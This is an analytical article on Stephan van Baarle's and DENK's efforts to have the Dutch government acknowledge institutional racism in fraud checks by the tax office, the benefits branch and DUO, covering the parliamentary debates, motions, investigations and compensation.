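# Stephan van Baarle's demand that the Dutch government admit institutional racism in fraud detection

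## What the government admitted about the tax office in 2022

Stephan van Baarle has sat in the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) for DENK since 2021 and has led the party since August 2023. DENK is a small party that two former Labour MPs founded in 2015, and it campaigns mainly against discrimination. For years, Van Baarle has pressed ministers to acknowledge institutional racism in how public bodies look for fraud, and to change those bodies accordingly.

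On 30 May 2022 the cabinet admitted that there was institutional racism at the tax office (Belastingdienst). It used the term to mean embedded rules, procedures or habits that disadvantage people because of their descent, whether or not anyone intends it. The admission also covered the benefits branch (Toeslagen), which pays income-related benefits such as the childcare benefit and belonged to the tax office until a reorganisation. Van Baarle spoke for DENK in the general debate on discrimination that spring, and Farid Azarkan, then the party's leader, spoke in the debate on the tax office.

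### The register and the manuals

FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening) was the tax office's register of people whom staff had flagged as possible fraudsters. Marnix van Rij, who became state secretary (junior minister) for finance in January 2022, told MPs that it grew out of an Excel list that the Rotterdam office started in 2001. The list spread without proper supervision and was called FSV from 2014. Van Rij and Azarkan both put the number of people on it at about 270,000 in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport Fraude Signalering Voorziening van de Belastingdienst*, the official record of a debate that followed the cabinet's admission. Many of those people did not know they were on the register. Van Rij estimated that between 5,000 and 14,000 people got into debt relief too late or not at all. He said the register also included real fraudsters, and that the tax office had rightly corrected the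 returns of 114,000 people in one group of 220,000.

One way taxpayers ended up on the register was through a process called "analysis at the gate", which Van Rij described in his letter of 30 May 2022 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). The tax office receives some 12 million income tax returns a year. Computer queries first picked out returns with a fiscal oddity, such as an amount that didn't match the office's other information. A small group of analysts then went through those returns by hand and chose which to examine more closely. Some got the code 1043, which meant an intensive check. Until 2018, the analysts' choice could also put the taxpayer in FSV.

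The problems arose in the step that analysts carried out by hand. PwC, the accountancy firm that investigated the process, found manuals from several years that tied fraud risk to nationality and age, among other things. One told analysts to pay extra attention to healthcare deductions from people whose surname ended in "-ić". The analysts had written these manuals themselves, and management had never approved them. PwC could not establish how far the manuals were followed in practice, which made it harder to determine later how they had affected people.

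### Van Baarle's case, eleven days before the letter

The Tweede Kamer's *Aanpak van discriminatie en racisme*, the record of the debate of 19 May 2022, opens with Van Baarle wheeling a hand trolley full of research reports into the chamber. He said the Netherlands was in a "racism crisis". According to the reports, 90% of estate agents and four in ten temp agencies discriminated, and pupils with a migration background got structurally lower school recommendations. Van Baarle said that structural racism was a fact, though people who raised these problems had been told for years that it was an opinion.

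Five days later Belhaj, an MP for the liberal party D66, gave similar figures in an explanation of vote on behalf of D66, DENK and five other parties. She said 47% of temp agencies had gone along with a request not to recruit staff of a certain ethnic background, and 85% of estate agents with a request not to let a home to people of foreign descent. These figures measure how willing recruiters and letting agents are to discriminate when a client asks. That is serious, but it is little evidence of how the state selects people for fraud checks.

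Van Baarle separately criticised the government for making plans without money, passing problems to a State Commission, waiting endlessly for a definition of racism, and continuing to use algorithms without knowing whether they discriminated. The national audit office had published a report on government algorithms the day before. The Socialist MP Leijten told the House that six of nine algorithms had failed the audit's test, and that the auditors had not even looked at human rights. The audit therefore couldn't show that the algorithms discriminated, but it did support Van Baarle's narrower claim that the government was in no position to know.

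Interior minister Hanke Bruins Slot replied that the cabinet had made an extra €12 million a year available to fight discrimination. She had asked the Human Rights Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) for advice on the definition and expected its answer within days. Van Rij would soon say whether FSV amounted to institutional racism.

Van Baarle ended the evening with four motions, two of them together with Belhaj. A motion is a text that states a view or asks the government to act. The minister advises the House for or against it, or leaves the matter to the House's judgement. The party groups then vote, often the following Tuesday. Adoption puts political pressure on a minister but does not bind the government in law, and an MP can also hold a motion back, as Van Baarle did with one that asked for a single overview of all plans and budgets. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties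 aanpak van discriminatie en racisme* has the results of 24 May for the other three:

| Motion | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van Baarle | A general public campaign against racism and discrimination | Rejected |
| Van Baarle | More frequent measurement of how willing victims are to file a complaint | Rejected |
| Van Baarle and Belhaj | A plan to improve how the criminal justice system handles discrimination cases | Adopted |

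None of them asked the government to call anything institutional racism. For that, the House was waiting for Van Rij.

Joost Eerdmans of the right-wing party JA21 was the sharpest opponent that evening. He accused DENK of making a business model out of race, and he saw nothing wrong with a tax office building risk profiles from age, nationality, dual nationality and unusual gifts. He thought its mistake was leaving innocent people on a list. Van Baarle asked him whether someone's nationality made that person's behaviour more likely to be fraudulent. "Not in itself," said Eerdmans. Van Baarle asked why it should then be used to select people. Eerdmans answered that people with dual nationality may have houses in several countries and scattered assets, which he considered worth investigating.

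Earlier in the debate, Van Baarle had told Eerdmans that he was confusing correlation with causation in crime figures. That reply doesn't quite work against risk profiling, because an indicator can help an inspector find errors without causing them. Eerdmans's argument is weak for a different reason. If the risk is an undeclared house abroad, the inspector can look for signs of one, and selecting on nationality mostly adds people who have a second passport but own no house abroad. Eerdmans also had no statistics to support what the analysts had written down. Belhaj told him that the tax office had started from an assumption with no basis, and Van Rij soon said much the same about the manuals.

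Eerdmans also tabled a motion with Ephraim of the Van Haga group stating that discrimination occurs in all groups but that the Netherlands is not a racist country. The motion failed, though hardly anyone disputed its conclusion. Van Baarle insisted that he had never called the Netherlands a racist country, and DENK and the other parties agreed in a joint statement, read out by Belhaj, that it isn't one. They objected to the claim in the motion's preamble that people often argue about racism from sentiment instead of facts.

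### The letter of 30 May

On 29 March 2022, Van Rij called passages in the manuals unacceptable and discriminatory, but said that he did not read racism in them. He later explained in the letter that people often use "racism" for an ideology that ranks races, and that he had found no such ideology.

He then switched to a different standard. Neither racism nor institutional racism has a fixed meaning in Dutch law, he wrote, and the Human Rights Institute had yet to give its advice on a legal definition of racism. In the meantime he would use the description of institutional racism from a paper the Institute had published in December 2021. The Institute describes it as ingrained mechanisms, procedures, habits or behaviour that put groups of people at a disadvantage because of their descent, often indirectly and in ways that are hard to recognise. This definition depends on the effect and does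 not require deliberate harm or racist ideology. It is therefore broader than racism in the ideological sense, so a minister can admit institutional racism while still denying ideological racism.

Van Rij concluded that two passages in the manuals fell under the Institute's description. One listed "nationalities with a striking pattern of expenses" as a fraud risk. The other singled out gifts to church institutions by *allochtonen*, a Dutch term for people of foreign descent, when the gifts were entered only in capital letters. The analysts had not substantiated either passage.

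Van Rij listed three more practices at the benefits branch. It had used nationality as an indicator in its risk classification model without a proper basis, kept the second nationality of Dutch applicants in its benefits system, and used the nationality of childcare-benefit applicants in its work against organised fraud. The data protection authority had already fined the service for all three. Van Rij acknowledged that these practices could make a manual review more likely for people of another nationality, people on low incomes and single people. He called the result an unintended inequality and a form of institutional racism as the Institute describes it.

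The case against the benefits branch is stronger. The Institute defines institutional racism by its effect, and in the benefits branch Van Rij could point to a model that raised some people's chance of being checked. At the gate he had only the text of the manuals, which fits that definition rather badly, because nobody could reconstruct how often analysts had acted on it. But an instruction to distrust foreigners' gifts is arguably an ingrained procedure in itself, however many people it harmed, and Van Rij seems to have seen it that way.

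The admission was limited. It concerned particular practices, some of them up to fourteen years old, which Van Rij contrasted with the far larger body of work that both services do. He concluded, in cautious wording, that institutional racism "has been able to take place" in the two services. He made no general finding of unlawful discrimination, because whether the tax office had broken the law had to be decided case by case or for groups of similar cases. Risk profiling would continue because the government can't check everyone.

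The letter also reported on a search for other lists. Staff had handed in more than two hundred files with nationalities or fraud signals, and 119 of them met the criteria. A committee rated 39 of these as high risk. Three files were named after a nationality (Bulgarian) and one after a population group (Antillean). Van Rij stood by a 2019 decision to stop using nationality in enforcement unless there was an explicit and sound basis for it.

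### When a distinction is discrimination

Van Rij set out the legal test for telling a permissible distinction from a forbidden one, which is essential if profiling stays. The distinction must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must be suitable for reaching it. There must also be no less harmful way to reach that aim (subsidiarity), and the harm must be in proportion to the gain (proportionality). A distinction that fails any of these requirements is discrimination.

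One hard case Van Rij cited was a list of suspect charities in the analysts' manual for 2020. The list went back to a 2015 criminal investigation into large-scale fraud, in which people had used forged receipts to claim tax deductions for gifts they had never made. Most of the charities on the list were mosques. Van Rij wrote that nobody had set out to select Muslims, but that the list could still amount to an indirect distinction by religion. An indirect distinction, in which a criterion that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, is indirect discrimination if it has no justification.

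He left the outcome open, so it is worth running the test.

Stopping people from deducting gifts they never made is a legitimate aim, and unlike the passage about church gifts, this list was based on a real investigation.

Suitability is harder to establish, because the investigation dated from 2015 and the manual from 2020. Someone would have to show that a gift to a listed charity was still more likely to be false five years later. It also matters who forged the receipts. If the donors or their advisers did it, the mosque's name is weak evidence about the next donor.

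The list looks weakest on subsidiarity. The tax office could ask everyone who deducts a large gift for proof of payment, whichever charity received it. It could also draw a random sample. In the debate on FSV, the Labour MP Nijboer said random sampling would rule out discrimination, although he did not want to give up risk selection altogether. The tax office would have to explain why such methods were not enough.

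Proportionality depends on how many honest donors must go through a check for every forged receipt, and on how burdensome that check is. Months of intensive scrutiny are a significant burden, unlike a request for a bank statement.

The list might still be justifiable, but only if records show why each charity was on it and what the checks found. Van Rij conceded that documents on the gate process were missing or defective, and that this made an assessment difficult and perhaps impossible. This is a bad outcome for the people affected, because the state may no longer be able to find out whether it had the justification it needs.

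### Azarkan and the debate on FSV

When the House debated FSV later in 2022, Azarkan spoke for DENK. He asked Van Rij for an apology in the chamber as well as by letter, and for generous compensation. He also pressed Folkert Idsinga of the VVD, the largest governing party, on nationality. Idsinga first said that nationality can matter for tax, for example in a scheme for temporary workers from abroad. Azarkan replied that checking whether someone qualifies for a scheme differs from treating nationality as a sign of fraud, and Idsinga agreed with that narrower point. But Idsinga was worried by what civil servants had told him, which was that little checking was going on, partly because staff had become afraid of it. Van Rij answered that checks and fraud investigations continued, but he wanted more supervision.

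The independent MP Pieter Omtzigt, who had asked for the debate, found the admission puzzling. "How can you be institutionally racist without anyone acting that way?" he asked. He did not doubt the injustice, but he suspected that the tax office had again produced one that was attributed to nobody. Somebody had written the rule about surnames ending in "-ić", he said, and somebody had put that manual into use. Van der Woude, a VVD colleague of Idsinga's, had raised a related doubt in May, asking what people mean by institutional racism and what they hope to achieve by using the term.

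Van Rij answered by citing the Institute's paper, in which "institutional" means that racism in the institution goes beyond isolated incidents, even if nobody put it there on purpose. Instructions about ethnicity that have nothing to do with tax fit that description. He added that the tax office did know who had written the manuals, that he had seen no sign of deliberate approval from above, and that managers who don't know what happens in their own departments have failed as leaders.

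Azarkan accepted the term but disliked the comfort it offered, saying that people discriminate, not institutions. He questioned whether a programme of training and conversation was the right response if officials had violated the first article of the constitution, which forbids discrimination. He also asked how many people had been called to account over the way of working. Van Rij answered that 21 had, not all of whom still worked there.

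Omtzigt and Azarkan had a point that the word can be convenient, but the Institute's description doesn't create the problem they saw. It lets a minister admit a wrong without first proving intent, and he can still name who wrote a rule and who let it pass.

Van Rij offered less compensation than DENK wanted. The tax office would review refused deductions for gifts and healthcare costs from 2012 to 2019, which affected about 11,000 people, and would compensate those whom FSV had kept out of debt relief. About 220,000 others would get an apology, but no money unless they could prove damage. Azarkan said this reversed the burden of proof, because people had told him they asked for their own information and didn't get it. He did obtain promises of a further attempt to trace which organisations had received FSV data and a more active effort to reach victims through the tax office's contact point.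 He dropped a motion he had prepared because of the first promise, and said the second would make another motion unnecessary.

Van Rij told the House that the tax office was the first government organisation to admit that institutional racism occurred there. He also insisted that the tax office as a whole was not institutionally racist, saying that a fairly small group had been involved and that not every regional office had used the manuals. Kröger, of the green party GroenLinks, had asked at the start of the debate how much further the problem reached, and whether anyone knew. Nobody in the cabinet had an answer yet, and within a year the same question came up about the checks on student grants.

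## Fraud checks on student grants, 2023 to 2026

DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) pays Dutch student grants and checks for their misuse. Students who have left home get a higher grant than those who live with their parents. From September 2023 the amounts in higher education would be €275 and €110 a month, so a student who falsely registered at another address could gain almost €2,000 a year. The checks had to establish where the student actually lived.

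On 21 June 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the news programme NOS op 3 reported that almost all the students who fought DUO's accusations in court had a migration background. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the education minister, announced an outside investigation the same day.

### How DUO chose whom to visit

DUO first gave each student a score, which Dijkgraaf later explained to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Fraudebestrijding door DUO* (2024). The score depended on the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's address and the parental home. Students in vocational education (mbo) got a weight of about 1.2, students at universities of applied sciences 1, and students at research universities 0.8. Younger students and those who lived close to their parents also scored higher. DUO ranked everyone in a very long list and selected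 only the top 50, so students near the bottom would not be checked even if their address was false.

Staff then examined the selected students by hand for reasons to visit, such as registration at a relative's address. External inspectors visited the address for DUO and wrote a report. If they repeatedly found nobody at home, they sometimes asked the neighbours. DUO used the report to decide whether to reclaim the grant and impose a fine. Students usually had no contact with DUO itself until they objected to that decision.

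DUO's predecessor and several other government bodies drew up the criteria around 2010, based on their own experts' experience. They tried the model in a few municipalities, found that it caught more irregularities than random checks did, and then left it unchanged for more than a decade. When DUO tested it, the type of education and the student's age made no difference, and distance mattered less than the model assumed. The three criteria also overlapped, because vocational students tend to be younger and to live closer to their parents.

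The score did not use nationality or descent. Dijkgraaf said that people at DUO and the ministry had taken this as proof that the outcome couldn't discriminate either, which he called naive. People with a migration background more often prefer to live near their parents, so a score based on distance from the parents' home selects them more often.

### Van Baarle's motion of June 2023

In a short debate on 22 June, Van Baarle asked whether this was "a new benefits scandal", referring to the affair in which the benefits branch had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Rechtmatig en behoorlijk gebruik afkomst- en seksegerelateerde indicatoren*, he cites the journalists' figure of 97% and describes shoddy home visits, including one where an intern had to establish whether someone lived at the address. He said it smelled of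 discrimination.

Van Baarle's motion asked for an urgent independent investigation into how the algorithm had come about, whether anyone had validated it and whether it discriminated in practice. He also wanted the investigators to look for blacklists, examine how officials judged and treated students, and count the cases in which discrimination had done harm. The motion called for binding measures to correct any abuses directly and permanently. He did not ask Dijkgraaf to call the matter institutional racism.

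Dijkgraaf liked most of this but objected to the last two demands. He did not expect to isolate the effect of the algorithm, so he could not promise a count of the people it had harmed. He also thought the binding measures would go much too far if they meant compensation for particular people. Van Baarle replied that some students might have accepted a wrong accusation without ever objecting, and that an investigation that ignored possible victims would be pointless. They could not agree on a text that evening, so Van Baarle held the motion back.

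On 27 June, Van Baarle and Van der Laan (2023) put forward a new, milder version in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Van Baarle en Van der Laan*. It asked whether the harm to groups of students could be determined, and it asked the government to change DUO's working method if the findings justified it. Civil servants had told the minister in the Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Kamerbrief naar aanleiding van aangepaste motie uit het Tweeminutendebat* (2023) that this met both of his objections. Dijkgraaf (2023) therefore left the motion to the House's judgement in *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*.

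The House adopted it the same day. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rechtmatig en behoorlijk gebruik van afkomst- en seksegerelateerde indicatoren* (2023), seventeen groups voted in favour, from the Socialists and DENK to the VVD and the strictly Protestant SGP. The same seventeen groups also adopted a motion by Van der Laan, her D66 colleague Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Baarle to stop using risk profiles and check only random samples until more was known. Dijkgraaf had already announced that step in the debate. He thought random checks would certainly be less effective but were the wisest option for now.

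Changing the students' legal position had less support. Westerveld of GroenLinks pointed out that DUO only had to make it plausible that a student lived elsewhere, while the student needed hard evidence to refute it. She softened her motion into a request to consider, after the investigation, whether the burden of proof should lie with DUO. The motion still failed because the VVD, the CDA and the SGP voted against it.

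Because of Van Baarle's concession, the investigators did not have to count victims. But Dijkgraaf did base their research questions partly on the motion, in a July letter that Rijksoverheid (2023) published. On 22 June, Van Baarle had also pointed out that switching off the model would not stop a prejudiced inspector at the door, and he asked for a clear instruction for the people who carried out the visits.

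### What the 97% measured

The figure came from a survey of lawyers, reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). The journalists approached 70 lawyers, and 32 shared information. These 32 had defended students in 376 cases and said the student had a migration background in 367 of them. That is 97.6%, which is why some reports say 97% and others 98%.

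This is a share of litigants, so it doesn't measure how likely DUO was to select a student. Measuring that requires knowing what fraction of students with a migration background DUO checked, and what fraction of other students. The journalists had neither number, and DUO couldn't supply them because it did not register origin. A selected student also appeared in the survey only if the inspector found against them, DUO imposed a penalty, the student fought it, and their lawyer was one of the 32 who answered. Dijkgraaf later said that DUO had reclaimed 10,617 grants over eleven years, so the 376 cases are less than 4% of the total.

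The journalists' 97% figure was a very good reason to investigate, but a poor estimate of what the investigators would find. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the students on the higher grant had a migration background. If selection alone had produced the figure, DUO must have picked these students about 95 times as often as others. But the same figure would result if they were a little over three times as likely as others to be selected, to be penalised after a visit, to contest the penalty, and to have one of these 32 lawyers. Some of those differences could be innocent, since a lawyer may draw many clients from one community. A harsher judgement during the home visit, however, would also be discrimination.

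MPs continued to misread the journalists' percentage. In March 2024 Van Zanten of the farmers' party BBB told the House that 97% of all students whom DUO checked had a migration background and that 75% had demonstrably committed fraud, and she concluded that the algorithm seemed to work well. Both numbers appear to come from the court cases, about three-quarters of which DUO won. Dijkgraaf corrected the 97% claim that evening, explaining that the journalists' percentage concerned students who had lodged an objection.

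PwC, which had also investigated the tax office, carried out the outside investigation the House had asked for. Its *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs* covers the checks from 2012 to 2023. PwC had no data on individual students' origin, so it looked at where they lived. According to a memo from the Ministerie van OCW (2024), PwC could not guarantee that DUO had treated like cases alike, and students in neighbourhoods with many residents with a migration background were checked more often than others. Dijkgraaf added that they were checked more often than the risk profile would predict, which suggests that the risk score was not the only cause of the difference.

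Not every student in such a neighbourhood has a migration background, and many students who have one live elsewhere. PwC's comparison of neighbourhoods can therefore blur a difference between individuals.

The next study did not have that weakness. At DUO's request, the national statistics office CBS linked its own data on migration background to the records of the checks. Algorithm Audit, an organisation that examines algorithms for bias, analysed the figures for each step of the process in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*. Civil servants warned in the Ministerie van OCW's *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024) that the results were not directly comparable with PwC's because the methods differed, but their impression was that the distortion was even stronger than they had thought. The study is the best evidence of the three, and it supports the journalists' suspicion,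 but not their number as a measure of selection.

Random checks found much less misuse than DUO's old method, which is a difficulty for DENK's side of the argument. After the switch, DUO checked 356 students and decided that ten of them did not live at their registered address, but it could not settle the matter for 52 others. That is a rate of about 3%, compared with between 31% and 45% under the old method, depending on whose count one uses. The old rate is partly overstated, because about a fifth of the students who had to repay later won their objection or appeal. Even after a generous correction, though, the old method clearly found more misuse than random selection would. Since age and type of education contributed nothing, distance and the manual selection must explain the difference, and these are also the most likely sources of the bias.

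### Indirect or institutional

Dijkgraaf concluded on 1 March 2024 that DUO's checks had involved indirect discrimination. He apologised on behalf of the cabinet for the careless design and maintenance of the process, and for making some groups, including students with a migration background and vocational students, disproportionately likely to get a home visit. Beckerman of the Socialist Party asked why he did not apologise to students whom DUO had wrongly accused. Dijkgraaf answered that the investigators had studied populations, not individual files.

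Doğukan Ergin spoke for DENK in the debate on 21 March, which he had requested. Van Baarle did not speak. Ergin praised the apology but not its wording. According to the Tweede Kamer record of the opening speeches, he asked what was so indirect about officials discussing in 2010 that the selection picked out people whose surnames didn't sound Dutch. External inspectors had noticed some prejudice in 2013. "This is rock-hard institutional discrimination," he said, and he hoped the minister would acknowledge it.

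Blaauw of the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, attacked the apology from the opposite position. He argued that if PwC could not guarantee that DUO had treated similar cases equally, it could not guarantee that DUO had treated them unequally either. That would be a fair point if PwC had found nothing else. Dijkgraaf replied that he had combined two findings, that the criteria were skewed and that they correlated with particular neighbourhoods. He did not see how one could then avoid concluding that DUO had treated similar cases unequally.

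He told Ergin that the list of surnames resulted from the criteria and that nobody had selected on names. He said that DUO and the ministry had been "insufficiently responsive" to the warnings and, as he also put it, had slept through the alarm clock. He said he could guarantee that there had been no direct discrimination, because the process used no data on descent. He did not adopt the word "institutional".

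That guarantee was rather strong, because staff selected students by hand after the scoring and PwC had not investigated the conduct of the external inspectors. The model did not use students' descent, but that doesn't prove that no one considered it.

Ruling out direct discrimination also did not answer Ergin, because the cabinet's 2022 description of institutional racism includes indirect and unintended disadvantage. Indirect discrimination is a legal judgment about a rule, and it can apply from the day the rule takes effect. The description of institutional racism concerns an organisation's habits, so it matters how long the rule lasted and how people responded to signs that something was wrong.

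By that standard DUO looks like a fairly clear case. The model ran for more than ten years without a proper evaluation, and PwC found that there had been warnings on four occasions. DUO suggested an outside investigation in 2022, but nobody carried one out until the journalists published. An indirect link to descent is enough to meet the standard, so DUO's model can meet it even though the link was only through distance, whereas the tax office's manuals mentioned nationality outright. The effect was also much better documented at DUO than for the manuals.

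Ergin's term, "institutional discrimination", is slightly wider than institutional racism and would also fit the treatment of vocational students. Dijkgraaf did not regard this treatment as discrimination under the equal treatment act, which doesn't cover type of education, but he agreed that DUO had singled the students out for no good reason.

### Repayment and damages

In March 2024, Ergin and Beckerman asked for a study of how to compensate students. Dijkgraaf advised against it because he wanted to talk to the students first. They then softened their request in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Ergin en Beckerman* (2024), asking only that the government not rule out compensation in advance. In November 2024, the next cabinet decided to reverse every fine and repayment that DUO had imposed through the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained the underlying information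 unlawfully. The first refunds to students began in September 2025.

Damages followed on 2 April 2026. Rianne Letschert, the education minister by then, accepted in the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) that the state was liable. DUO's decisions had violated the ban on discrimination and data protection law, and the home visits had violated the students' right to privacy. She announced the following offers:

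| Group | Approximate size | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit, no penalty | 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit and a fine or repayment | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited in the pilots of 2009–2012 | At most 4,000 | One of these amounts, if they come forward |

Letschert expected the operation to cost €80 million, about half of it for implementation. She wanted to start after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030. DUO would handle the claims itself, although former students had questioned whether it could be objective. Anyone who chooses an individual assessment permanently loses the standard offer, has to prove the damage, and may receive less.

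For that reason Ergin wanted students to see everything DUO had on their case. He told Letschert in April 2026 that an agency answers an ordinary request with only the documents it considers relevant, and that parents in the benefits scandal had run into the same problem. She considered his motion on this unnecessary because students could already ask for their files.

Boomsma of JA21 thought it unjust to reward people for fraud and wanted to limit the payment offers to students whom DUO had wrongly accused. Letschert admits in her letter that some of the money will go to students who really did live at home. But she told him that nobody knows who they are, and that the checks had breached their privacy as well. Paying only the roughly 2,200 students who won an objection or appeal would leave out everyone who was innocent but never fought the decision, the group Van Baarle had worried about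 in 2023.

### The new checks

DUO and the ministry were still developing a new checking process in April 2026. Dijkgraaf had never wanted to stay with random checks, which he called the dumbest method because they catch few people, cost a lot and bother many honest students. He thought that a group with twice the risk of misuse should get twice as many checks, not a hundred times as many. This is a sensible limit, but applying it requires measuring the risk without relying on the results of earlier, skewed checks. The random samples are useful for this, even if they find few cases of misuse.

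Ergin asked in a motion for an outside test of the new approach for proportionality, bias, and direct and indirect discrimination before DUO rolls it out. Letschert says in the Tweede Kamer's *Hoger onderwijs, studiefinanciering en DUO* (2026) that she is willing to have the entire process tested externally once it exists. She left the motion to the House's judgement, and the vote was due on 21 April 2026.

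Her promise covers more than an earlier motion. In *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Stultiens*, Bamenga and Stultiens (2024) asked for periodic independent tests of the algorithm, while Ergin's test would also cover the manual selection and the home visits. But Bamenga and Stultiens also asked the government not to use an algorithm that an independent body found unlawful, and Ergin's motion has no provision for what should happen if the new process fails.

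## The motion after the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy

While journalists were looking into DUO, a parliamentary inquiry committee was investigating why the Dutch state had come to pursue fraud so relentlessly. An inquiry is the House's most powerful investigative tool, and this one covered lawmaking, benefits, social security and the courts. The committee began in February 2022 with eight members, including Azarkan. Only three remained after the November 2023 election: the chair, Van Nispen of the Socialist Party; Maatoug of the combined GroenLinks-PvdA group; and Aartsen of the VVD.

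The Tweede Kamer's committee of inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), on 26 February 2024. It concluded that the legislature, the administration and the courts had all failed. Parliament had passed bad laws. The benefits branch had reclaimed a family's entire childcare benefit, sometimes more than €100,000, over a small flaw, and the highest administrative court had approved this until October 2019. The committee made nineteen recommendations and warned that the same thing could happen again tomorrow.

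### How the data pointed at the same people

The committee also concluded that the state had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment when it used personal data to look for fraud. Van Nispen explained this to MPs on 25 April 2024, in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024). He said that once politicians had chosen to work with risk profiles, agencies searched for fraud more and more often within the same small group of people. The benefits branch disproportionately checked people of foreign descent, people on low incomes and single mothers, which he called discrimination.

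One selection method was known as hot/hor, short for "high benefit, high risk". In the Tweede Kamer's record of that afternoon, Maatoug says that parents on the lowest incomes get 96% of their childcare costs back, so they receive the largest payments. Selecting large payments therefore means selecting poor parents before looking for any sign of fraud. According to Van Baarle, Nigerian or Dominican nationality was also a factor in this method.

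The benefits branch's risk classification model, which Van Rij had already mentioned in his letter of May 2022, instead gave weights to several indicators. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and so could the age of someone's citizen service number (BSN), which officials used to estimate how long that person had been in the Netherlands. An adult with a recent number has probably come from abroad, so the BSN indicator can pick out immigrants who have since become Dutch and whom the nationality indicator would miss.

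### Van Baarle's questions to the committee

Van Baarle spoke on 23 April, the first day of the debate. In the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, he calls the benefits scandal a terrible example of institutional racism and asks whether the committee recognises this. He had reason to ask, because Bamenga of D66 had remarked earlier that day that the committee had written little about institutional racism and had only referred to the cabinet's admission. Van Baarle spoke as if the committee had described institutional racism as one of the causes of the scandal, which somewhat overstated what the report said.

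Van Nispen answered two days later. He described institutional racism in much the same way as the cabinet had in 2022 and said that, by that standard, "yes, that was indeed the case" in the tax office's fraud control. He added that the committee had mentioned it in the report and that the cabinet had established it too. However, the committee gave a plain yes only after Van Baarle and Bamenga asked.

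That "yes" applied to the tax office, with the benefits branch's risk model as the example. Van Nispen was more careful about SyRI, a system that combined large amounts of personal data to find social security fraud in so-called problem neighbourhoods. He cited a court ruling that SyRI carried a real risk of indirect discrimination. He also confirmed that the benefits branch had engaged in ethnic profiling, which he described as distinguishing between people by criteria such as nationality without objective justification.

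Van Baarle learned much less when he asked where the indicators had come from, including who had decided that a Nigerian passport was suspicious or that the BSN could stand in for a migration background. Van Nispen said the committee could not look inside people's heads. Maatoug said that officials had devised, developed and tested the risk model in a single weekend, known as the coronation weekend, and that the committee had found no written documents about it, though it had searched for them and asked witnesses in public hearings.

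Van Baarle found this very unsatisfactory. He asked whether there was really not a single email about the use of dual nationality, and whether the committee had also examined the "breeding rooms" where the tax office had developed its models for years. Then he asked whether anyone had destroyed information. Maatoug wanted to check that before answering, because she might otherwise draw on confidential material. Van Nispen did not return to the question in his short closing speech.

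"Someone is responsible for this," Van Baarle said in his second speech, and he promised to take the question to the government. The missing records weaken the demand that somebody answer for the institutional racism, but not the finding that it occurred, which doesn't depend on anyone's motive. Omtzigt had complained in 2022 that nobody seemed to have caused the injustice, and after a two-year inquiry it was still impossible to name the people who had chosen these indicators.

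Van Baarle also objected that the committee had proposed only one measure aimed explicitly at discrimination. He wanted a complete ban on the use of race, ethnicity and nationality in risk profiling, compulsory training, and heavier penalties for people who discriminate in their work. Van Nispen thought this undervalued the report. He said that discrimination is already illegal, so in principle it needs no new prohibition, and that several other recommendations would help, such as testing laws against the constitution and improving access to legal aid.

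The one explicit measure was to bring unilateral government decisions, such as setting a benefit or using a risk profile, under the General Equal Treatment Act (Algemene wet gelijke behandeling), which does not cover them. People who think the state has discriminated against them must go to a civil court, which is slow and expensive. Under the committee's proposal, they could take their complaint to the Human Rights Institute for free.

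Kamminga of the VVD wondered whether this was necessary if laws had a hardship clause. Van Baarle replied that such a clause wouldn't stop an agency from making another discriminatory risk profile, and Van Nispen later agreed that it was no substitute. They were right, because a hardship clause lets an agency depart from the law when the outcome is too harsh for a particular person, but it doesn't help someone whom a profile has singled out for a check and who may never find out why.

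### The motion of 25 April 2024

Van Baarle had co-signed a broad motion by Stultiens of GroenLinks-PvdA, in which the House endorsed the committee's analysis, conclusions and recommendations. He also tabled his own motion because, he said, one group had refused to endorse one of the conclusions.

That group was the PVV, by then the largest in the House. On 23 April Van Baarle had asked its MP Edgar Mulder whether the benefits scandal had violated people's right to equal treatment. Mulder kept asking for context, then accused Van Baarle of confusing racism with institutional racism and pointed out that Van Rij had found no ideology that ranks races. He said the word loses its force if people use it for things that aren't racist. This was a fair warning, but it did not answer Van Baarle's question about equal treatment. When Van Baarle repeated the question, Mulder said that the PVV was in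 favour of using nationality, and that there was nothing wrong with recording that someone is Swedish or Canadian. Van Baarle objected to giving people risk points for their nationality, not to recording it where there was a reason to.

In the *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (2024), he gives three grounds:

1. The committee concluded that the use of data to fight fraud had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment.
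2. It also concluded that agencies had more often seen certain groups as possible fraudsters.
3. It based this on the use of personal data such as nationality and dual nationality, which in some cases was unnecessary, had no legal basis and led to unequal treatment.

In the motion, the House then endorses the conclusion that the right to equal treatment was violated and asks the government to state in its response to the report "with which additional measures" it will prevent the state from violating that right. The motion does not contain the term "institutional racism".

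The first ground only repeats the conclusion that Van Baarle wanted the House to endorse. The second is not enough to support that conclusion, because an agency can have a good reason to check one group more often than another. The argument therefore depends on the third, because an agency that treats people differently by nationality, with neither a need nor a legal basis, fails the legal test that Van Rij set out in 2022.

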